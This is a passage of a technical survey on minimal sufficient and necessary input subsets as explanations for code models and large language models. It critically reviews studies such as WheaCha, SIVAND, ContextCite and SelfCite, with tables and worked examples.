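The replacement in the second step helps to show whether the model needs a particular name or only the form of the expression. If the model makes the same prediction when an unknown word replaces "bar" in "foo.bar", it needs the form but not the name.

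Trying every combination is practical because, for more than a million programs, the first step never needed more than three statements. The table compares the average number of tokens with that from delta debugging under the same conditions. The last column gives the share of subsets in which every statement is a single identifier. Ranges cover different datasets.

| Model | Task | Delta debugging | WheaCha | Identifiers only |
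|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | method naming | 14.2–17.1 | 8.5–9.9 | 50–59% |
| seq-GNN | method naming | 10.0–14.8 | 5.7–6.8 | 64–78% |
| GGNN | misused variable | 14.2 | 6.8 | 53% |
| CodeBERT | describing code | 13.6 | 6.8 | 49% |

For a method that sorts an array, the subset contained only the variable name "swapped". Two of the networks also receive information about how data flows between variables, but at most 2.7% of their subsets depended on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that all four models rely mainly on names, which slightly overstates the result for CodeBERT (49%).

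This is better evidence than a sufficiency test could give, because the necessity test runs the model on a program that is complete except for a small part. Such an input is much closer to ordinary code than a lone identifier is. If deleting one name from an otherwise intact program changes the answer, the name mattered in that program. The small size of the subsets is weaker evidence, because a search for the smallest subset removes as much as it can.

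The second step guarantees only that no single element can be removed. To find out whether smaller subsets existed, Wang and colleagues tried every smaller combination of tokens for 79,208 programs, which took almost three months, and found none. Most claims of minimality lack this kind of proof. The check covered only programs that were short or had small subsets to begin with, and only four naming models, which did not include GGNN or CodeBERT.

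Weighting methods often missed some of the tokens in the subset. Integrated gradients ranked the whole subset in the top half of tokens for only 9–14% of programs, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) for 6–16%, and attention for 51–63%. Wang and colleagues say this was to be expected, since the methods measure different things. But the top 90% of tokens by integrated gradients contained the whole subset for only 23–30% of programs, while a random 90% would contain a given set of seven nearly half the time (0.9⁷ = 0.48). So integrated gradients ranked at least one of these tokens in the bottom 10% more often than chance would. This may be related to its baseline, an embedding of zeros, which was among the worst fillers in the tests on language models.

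### The retraining check

Wang and colleagues also worried that their fragments were unfamiliar to the models. They took ROAR's idea of retraining and changed it, so that they could still say something about the original model:

1. They generated fragments of the training programs like those their search produces.
2. They asked 458 students and 84 professional developers whether the original program's label suited each fragment. A fragment kept the label if two people agreed. Otherwise it got a new label that appeared nowhere in the original data.
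3. They retrained each model on the original programs and a balanced mix of accepted and rejected fragments.
4. They ran the search again on the test programs and compared the new subsets with the old ones.

The subset was identical for 92.5 to 97.3% of the programs, compared with 37.8 to 46.2% with SIVAND. Wang and colleagues conclude that their subsets are what the original models used, and that unfamiliar inputs distort SIVAND's subsets.

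The check does answer the worry that a model's response to `mItems.add();` was an accident of training. An accidental response would probably have changed often once the model had seen such fragments, and the response seldom changed. But the retraining may have helped to produce this result. The accepted fragments teach the model to answer "addItem" on pieces that people associate with adding an item, which is what the search then tests. A model that had previously given the answer for some other reason could learn to give it because of these pieces.

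The comparison with SIVAND isn't quite fair either. The added fragments come from one to three statements, chosen by the first step of Wang and colleagues' own method. SIVAND's delta debugging mostly tests large programs with pieces missing, and retraining included few of those. SIVAND also returns the first 1-minimal fragment its search reaches, and a slight change in the model can change which fragment that is, so a search for the minimum would be more stable whether or not its result is faithful.

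A similar point applies to their other criticism, that SIVAND is flawed because deleting its fragment from a program almost never changes the prediction, as they report. This tests whether the fragment is necessary, which SIVAND was never meant to guarantee. Still, the finding matters for anyone who reads such a fragment as what the model relied on, because in nearly every case the rest of the program was enough to produce the same prediction.

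### Where the definition strains

Requiring both properties works well on the toy review, where it selects "excellent" and "superb" together.

The definition works less well for the OR-like model of beer reviews, because either "creme brulee" or "smells amazing" is enough for that model. A sufficient subset must contain one complete phrase, and a necessary subset must contain a word from each phrase, so that removing it breaks both. The smallest subsets that are both sufficient and necessary have three words, and there are four of them, including "creme brulee smells" and "smells amazing creme". The second qualifies even though the score on the full review came entirely from "creme brulee". The definition is worded as if there were only one such subset, "the" wheat, but here it gives four, each with a stray word that makes no sense to a reader.

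Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that the wheat always exists. The proof starts from the claim that the whole body of a method is sufficient and necessary. It is certainly sufficient, but it is necessary only if the model gives a different answer on an empty method, which is an unstated assumption of the proof. A toy review of three "dull"s is a counterexample. Its total is −4, or −1 with all three words masked, so the decision is "negative" however many words one masks. No part of the review is necessary, so the wheat doesn't exist. This may seldom matter for method names, since a model would predict few of them from an empty body. It would matter for a vulnerability detector, which presumably classifies an empty program as safe, so many of its "safe" verdicts would have no explanation of this kind.

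### Names in newer models

The models discussed so far all predate the current generation of large language models. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models still rely on names. They renamed the identifiers in short programs without changing what the programs do, using either "anonymous" placeholders such as "var0" or "misleading" names from an unrelated program. In one test, they gave a model the code and two descriptions, one of the code itself and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names, and asked it to choose the correct one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

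| Model | Original names | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the four models, removing the names barely lowered performance, while replacing them with wrong ones lowered it by 20 points or more. Someone who had only tested removal would have concluded that these models don't need names, and might have wrongly added that they don't use them.

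The errors also reflect the new names. Given the beginning of a function that computes how far numbers lie from their average, with names taken from a function that counts odd and even numbers, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counted odd and even numbers. Warning the models that names might be unreliable, or showing them examples, narrowed the gap without closing it.

Names mattered much less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. In a control with 317 variables whose type could be worked out from nearby code, renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, in no consistent direction. These models therefore use more than names, but all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

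Newer models differ a good deal in how much renaming affects them. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs, then replaced the identifiers with common names from unrelated projects. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.4%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to about 76%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by as much when they rearranged the code and kept the names, and by nearly as much when they changed only the input values. The model apparently had trouble with any departure from the original test, and without those other conditions the renaming result could easily have been misread as heavy reliance on names. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings, which may not show every model at its best.

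Other results suggest that names still matter. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing them made models worse at predicting a program's output, a task that shouldn't depend on names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names led to more high-confidence errors. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to restore deliberately obfuscated code, and it kept names that were plausible but wrong. That needn't mean it misunderstood the code, since a model can copy a bad name and still follow the calculation.

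### Current vulnerability detectors

To complement P2IM, a detector can be tested by leaving the program whole and repairing only the flaw. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this with five language models trained to find vulnerabilities. The models were good at telling vulnerable code from unrelated safe code, but they raised many false alarms when the safe code was the repaired version of the same program. This method tests necessity by replacement. If a detector flags a program both before and after the repair, the flaw wasn't necessary for its verdict. The right answer is known, and the test avoids most of the problem with unfamiliar fragments because repaired programs are ordinary code.

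Huang and colleagues also found that the detectors performed worse after edits that preserve a program's meaning, and that performance depended weakly on how much text the repair had changed, with statistically detectable correlations below 0.1. Training the models to write out their reasoning reduced false alarms but made them miss more real vulnerabilities.

The data may be part of the cause. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) lists accidental cues that detectors can pick up, including variable names, formatting, and statements that can never run, such as a branch that executes only if 5 differs from 5. *VISION* (2025) trains detectors on pairs of programs that differ only slightly, to try to stop such cues from predicting the label.

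A separate question is whether a model's written explanation can be trusted. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 22 models as detectors, reasoning that a good detector is more likely to explain its findings reliably. That confuses accuracy with faithfulness, and the same tests suggest why this is risky, since renaming identifiers seemed to mislead some of the models. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compared two models that write explanations for a separate detector to use. GPT-5.4's explanations were more accurate for human readers than those of a smaller DeepSeek model, but they improved the detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. The qualities that make an explanation good for a reader evidently differ from those that make it useful to a classifier.

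*UntrustVul* (2025) uses explanations to identify vulnerability alerts that should not be trusted. In one correct alert, the vulnerable line received 8% of the explanation's weight and the function's signature 13%, while two lines in a different branch received 27% and 18%. The detector apparently flagged the function for the wrong reasons, and a developer who followed the highlighted lines would look in the wrong place. UntrustVul marks such alerts as untrustworthy by checking whether the highlighted lines resemble known vulnerable code or can influence any line that does. However, the explanation may not faithfully reflect how the detector reached its decision, in which case the tool would discard sound alerts because of a fault in the explanation.

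## Subsets of the prompt as explanations of large language models

A vulnerability detector outputs yes or no, so anyone can check whether its output stays the same on a shortened program. A large language model may output a paragraph or a whole program, and cutting its prompt nearly always changes some of the wording. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes to the output matter before they look for a sufficient subset of the prompt.

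Suppose a programmer gives a model two notes. One is a remark, "Prices are in cents." The other is a helper function, `def to_euros(cents): return cents / 100`. The programmer then asks for the body of a function that returns the total of a list of prices in euros, and the model writes `return to_euros(sum(prices))`. The request stays in the prompt and only the notes can be dropped. With invented probabilities, the model might behave like this:

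| Notes kept | Most probable output | Probability of the original line |
|---|---|---|
| both | `return to_euros(sum(prices))` | 0.60 |
| helper function | `return to_euros(sum(prices))` | 0.45 |
| remark about cents | `return sum(prices) / 100` | 0.001 |
| neither | `return sum(prices)` | 0.0001 |

The smallest sufficient subset then depends on what has to stay the same:

| What has to stay the same | Smallest sufficient subset |
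|---|---|
| the first word, "return" | neither note |
| the second word, "to_euros" | the helper function |
| at least half the original probability of the line | the helper function |
| what the line computes | either note |
| passing a test that prices of 250 and 250 give 5 | either note |
| passing a test that an empty list gives 0 | neither note |

Passing a test does not show that a line computes the same thing. A line that also rounded to whole euros would pass both tests but be wrong for most prices.

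The words the model has already written also serve as input for the next one. The bracket after "to_euros" needs neither note, because a function name is usually followed by a bracket. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product is tiny for long answers, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses the average log-probability per token:

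V(S) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(rₜ | S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where r₁, …, r_T is the original answer and S is the part of the context that remains. An average can hide a decisive change. Dropping the helper function lowers the log-probability of the example line by log(0.60/0.001) = 6.4, nearly all of it at the function's name. If the line were part of a 100-token answer that was otherwise unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.064.

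### One token at a time

*Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* requires only that the subset give the same next token as the full prompt. It applies Vafa and colleagues' greedy search to two small models, after fine-tuning them on incomplete inputs. One has 110 million parameters and completes Python code, and the other has 400 million and writes tests for Java methods. The Python experiments used 400 prompts with 30 samples each. Explaining a single token gives little information about a model in general, so the method sorts the selected tokens into categories such as loops and punctuation, and counts the tokens in each.

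The table gives some results for prompts that contained the beginning of a function. The counts are averages over the 30 rounds of sampling, and the last column is the median probability of tokens in each category.

| Category | Times selected | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| loops | 261 | 0.092 |

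The paper concludes that the model relies more on shallow syntactic cues than on program logic. But the counts don't adjust for how common each category is, and any program contains far more names and brackets than loops. If anything, the probabilities suggest that the model relies more on program logic.

The paper also takes a drop in entropy, from 18–21 bits for single tokens to about 10 bits for categories, as evidence that the categories capture structured reasoning. However, merging outcomes into groups can never raise entropy, and even arbitrary groups would usually lower it.

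In the user study, 37 researchers and students marked the tokens they thought responsible for a model's output. The overlap with the model's subsets (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either selection) was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. Yet when participants saw the model's subsets, 54% agreed with those for completion and 62% with those for tests, so people evidently accept explanations they wouldn't have given themselves. Both results concern plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper calls the subsets "faithful by design" because they are minimal and sufficient, but the greedy search guarantees only sufficiency.

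A stricter criterion compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the top one. Dropping the remark about cents leaves "to_euros" in first place but makes it less probable, a change only the stricter criterion would detect. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, mask one token at a time, measure how far the whole distribution shifts, and combine this with two measures taken inside the network. They tested the method on paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a relevant science passage. The score is the weight on the relevant part minus the weight on the irrelevant part. Because the weights add up to 1, the score can't exceed 1. The reported scores for their method are between 4.25 and 5.10, so they must measure something other than what the text describes.

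### The same answer

Alfageeh and colleagues used delta debugging to shorten prompts. They needed a way to compare whole answers, so they chose a task with formal output, in which the model turns programming requests into logical formulas by following a worked example. They counted a shortened example as sufficient if the model produced the same formulas as before for two test inquiries, and did so again when they repeated the test.

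Alfageeh and colleagues could remove between 38% (for Mistral-Small-24B) and 87% (for Llama-3.3-70B) of the full example's 1,749 characters. Notes on how one request relates to the next lost 73% of their characters on average, while labels such as "P1" lost 43%. The researchers describe what remains as the "causal core" of the example.

Their further tests cast doubt on the idea of a single core. They gave each model the examples shortened with the other five. At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model picks its most probable token, 22 of the 30 combinations gave usable output, with an average accuracy of 78%. The example shortened with Qwen-2.5-32B worked for none of the other models. At a temperature of 0.5, the search with the same model stopped at a longer version (about 97 tokens instead of 63), which worked for all the others, with an average accuracy of 93%.

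Different models may well rely on different parts of a prompt, so poor transfer doesn't make an explanation unfaithful. But the search returned two different subsets for one model, and the test doesn't show which of them, if either, reflects how that model used the full example. The study also covers only one worked example and two inquiries.

### Passing the same tests

For program repair, it makes sense to judge a model's output by running it rather than by its wording. Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026), in *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, study models that receive a bug report, the location of the fault and supporting code from elsewhere in the project. They call a subset of the supporting code sufficient if at least half of the patches that the model generates from it pass the project's tests. A minimal sufficient context is a sufficient subset that is also 1-minimal.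 They note that a bug may have several such contexts, for example when either of two helper functions would enable a correct patch.

The search has two phases. First, a genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising selections to look for any subset that leads to a passing patch. Delta debugging then removes whole files, then functions, then blocks of statements, replacing each deleted part with a comment that gives the number of missing lines. Using the model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the search found sufficient contexts for 3,157 of 10,000 sampled issues. On average, only 4.15 of 49.6 code segments were needed.

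This shows what is enough for the task, but not what the model used. In the running example, the remark about cents is enough to write a correct function, but it can't explain why the model called `to_euros`. One of Jia and colleagues' cases is similar. The developers of the plotting library Matplotlib fixed a bug by reading the stored value "_original_dpi". The minimal context doesn't mention that value, but it contains a line from which the model could work out the right number another way.

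The subset may not correspond to a decision that the model made on the full input. The search includes a genetic algorithm because a model can fail with all the supporting code and succeed with part of it. Without this phase, the search succeeded on 53% fewer issues, which suggests that such cases were common. A subset that turns a failure into a success can't explain the failed patch.

Jia and colleagues used the minimal contexts to train SWEzze, a small model that selects supporting code without access to the tests. The table shows how many of 500 real issues each of three larger models resolved. The larger models always received the bug report and the fault location.

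| Model | No supporting code | All supporting code | Code selected by SWEzze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 262 | 266 | 289 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 231 | 239 | 261 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 193 | 200 | 210 |

For many issues, then, the empty subset is sufficient. Adding context can also make the model fail. One issue required a maximum length on a username field, and the model solved it both with all the supporting code and with none. When another selection tool kept little more than one function, the model copied an irrelevant condition about hidden fields from it, and the patch failed. The empty subset was sufficient but this larger one wasn't, so sufficiency isn't monotone here either.

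### Removing sources and keeping only them

Much of the work on prompts is about which sentences of a document led the model to make a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this context attribution, and distinguishes sources that caused the model to make a statement from sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement as a result, the sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it.

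ContextCite deletes random selections of sentences and records the probability p of the original statement each time. It then fits a linear model,

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score, and a penalty sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only two sentences mattered much.

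Fitting a linear model to random deletions has an advantage over deleting one sentence at a time when a decision is overdetermined. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the left side of the equation is 2 if at least one is present and −2 if neither is. Deleting only one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. With random deletions and no penalty, the linear fit gives each a weight of 2. It correctly predicts the effect of deleting both, though it wrongly predicts that deleting one would matter.

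Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Deleting the sentences it scored highest consistently lowered the probability of the statement at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. They also planted instructions that took over the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence because the cause of the answer was known in advance.

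They then kept only the top sentences and asked the model to answer again. Its answers became more accurate on average, which means that some of them changed. In those cases, the selected sentences were not sufficient for the original answer.

All of this takes more computation when prompts are long. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs, too few to determine all the weights. The penalty still produces a short list of sentences, but the list is reliable only if few sentences matter. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of deleting each token separately can be estimated to within an error ε with a number of runs proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, however long the prompt is. For ε = 0.01 this is about 215, times a constant. The proof assumes that the joint effects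 of tokens shrink quickly enough as the number of tokens involved grows, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. Even exact values would miss two sentences that state the same fact, because deleting only one of them leaves the fact in the prompt.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, test the citations that a model writes into its own answers. For a statement r, a context C and cited sentences E, they compute

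drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E),

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C).

The drop measures necessity and the hold measures sufficiency. Their sum is the citation's score, and log p(r | C) cancels out. In the running example:

| Cited notes | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| helper function | 6.4 | −0.3 | 6.1 |
| remark about cents | 0.3 | −6.4 | −6.1 |
| both | 8.7 | 0 | 8.7 |

Citing everything would give the highest score, so the length of citations must be limited. Chuang and colleagues exclude citations of more than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence. The model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite, generates ten candidate citations for each statement, and the method keeps the one with the highest score.

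On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, this raised the citation F1 score from 64.1 to 68.8. The drop alone gave 66.6, and the hold alone gave 67.0. When the model was also trained to prefer its own best citations, the average over five datasets rose from 73.8 to 79.1. ContextCite reached 68.9 with 256 runs per statement, although it used a model that had not been trained to cite.

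The F1 score comes from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited sentences support the statement. The gains therefore show that the sentences the model depends on tend to support what it writes, but the score doesn't directly measure whether the model used those sentences. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes the two. It found evidence that Command-R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, sometimes chose its citations after the fact, since inserting short pieces of text into irrelevant documents affected what it cited. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that the model's internal computation must have used the cited document, which deleting and keeping text can't establish.

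### What the model already knows

A classifier of beer reviews has little information about a beer beyond the review, but a large language model may be able to answer a question without the document. If `to_euros` belonged to a popular library, the model might call it without either note. The empty context would be sufficient and neither note would be necessary, although the model might still have used the helper function when it was in the context.

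Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore measure everything against the model's accuracy without any context. With A for accuracy and k for the number of top-ranked passages,

sufficiency = (A(only top k) − A(none)) / (A(all) − A(none)),

necessity = (A(all) − A(without top k)) / (A(all) − A(none)).

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with four attribution methods.

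| Method | Sufficiency, k = 1 | Necessity, k = 1 | Sufficiency, k = 3 | Necessity, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The passage TokenShapley ranked highest recovered almost half of the benefit of the context, but removing it lost almost none of that benefit, as one would expect if other passages contained the same information. Oddly, removing one of TracLLM's passages did more damage than removing three. Either the remaining passages mislead the model when only the first is removed, or the measurements are noisy.

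Trinh and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on some of the source texts and ranked the passages again. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They call this unfaithful because they hold that a passage containing the answer contributes whether or not the model has already learned it. That standard is reasonable if users need to find supporting evidence, but if the model can now answer without a passage, a lower score may accurately describe the new model. A score near zero is therefore ambiguous, since the passage may be irrelevant or may repeat what the model has already learned.

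### Sampled answers

Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even settings meant to remove this randomness may not do so. Alfageeh and colleagues cite Atil and colleagues, who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% under such settings.

A single run is therefore a poor test of sufficiency. Repeating it once, as Alfageeh and colleagues did, helps only somewhat, because a prompt that works 70% of the time passes two tests in a row about half the time. When they ran each final prompt ten more times at a temperature of 0, four of the six models gave the original answer every time, compared with three at 0.5.

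Jia and colleagues require half of the patches to pass. If they drew four patches, a context that leads to a correct patch 40% of the time would have a 52% chance of counting as sufficient. A search that tries many contexts is likely to find some that pass by luck. ContextCite and SelfCite avoid this problem by computing the probability of the original answer instead of drawing new answers. But the original answer may have been an unlikely draw, in which case they explain an answer that the model would rarely repeat.

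### Handling fragments or guessing the rest

Deleting whole sentences from a document usually leaves readable text, and language models were trained on many short and incomplete documents. They may therefore handle such prompts better than the older question-answering models handled the single word "did". But a capable model can also infer what is missing, and then it reaches the same answer through a different computation from the one it used on the full prompt.

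*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) suggests that a model can fill in information missing from its prompt. In its experiment, Claude Opus 5 built simple prediction models for nine scientific tasks, given less and less information about each study. The median score was 0.88 with the full text of the paper and all the data, and 0.83 with some of the text removed. Without training data, it fell to 0.17. Claude evidently didn't need the whole description when it had the data, either because it could infer the task or already had knowledge of the field. The low score without data makes it unlikely that Claude had memorized the answers.

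The shortened examples from Alfageeh and colleagues allow the same two interpretations. Llama-3.3-70B needed only about 29 tokens of the worked example. It may have relied on little beyond those tokens when given the full example, or it may have reconstructed the format from the few tokens that remained.

Replacing information can show whether a model uses it in cases where deleting it can't. If the remark in the running example said "Prices are in tenths of a cent" and there were no helper function, a model that used the remark should divide by 1,000. If it still divided by 100, it would be guessing, even if it had given the right answer both with the original remark and without it.
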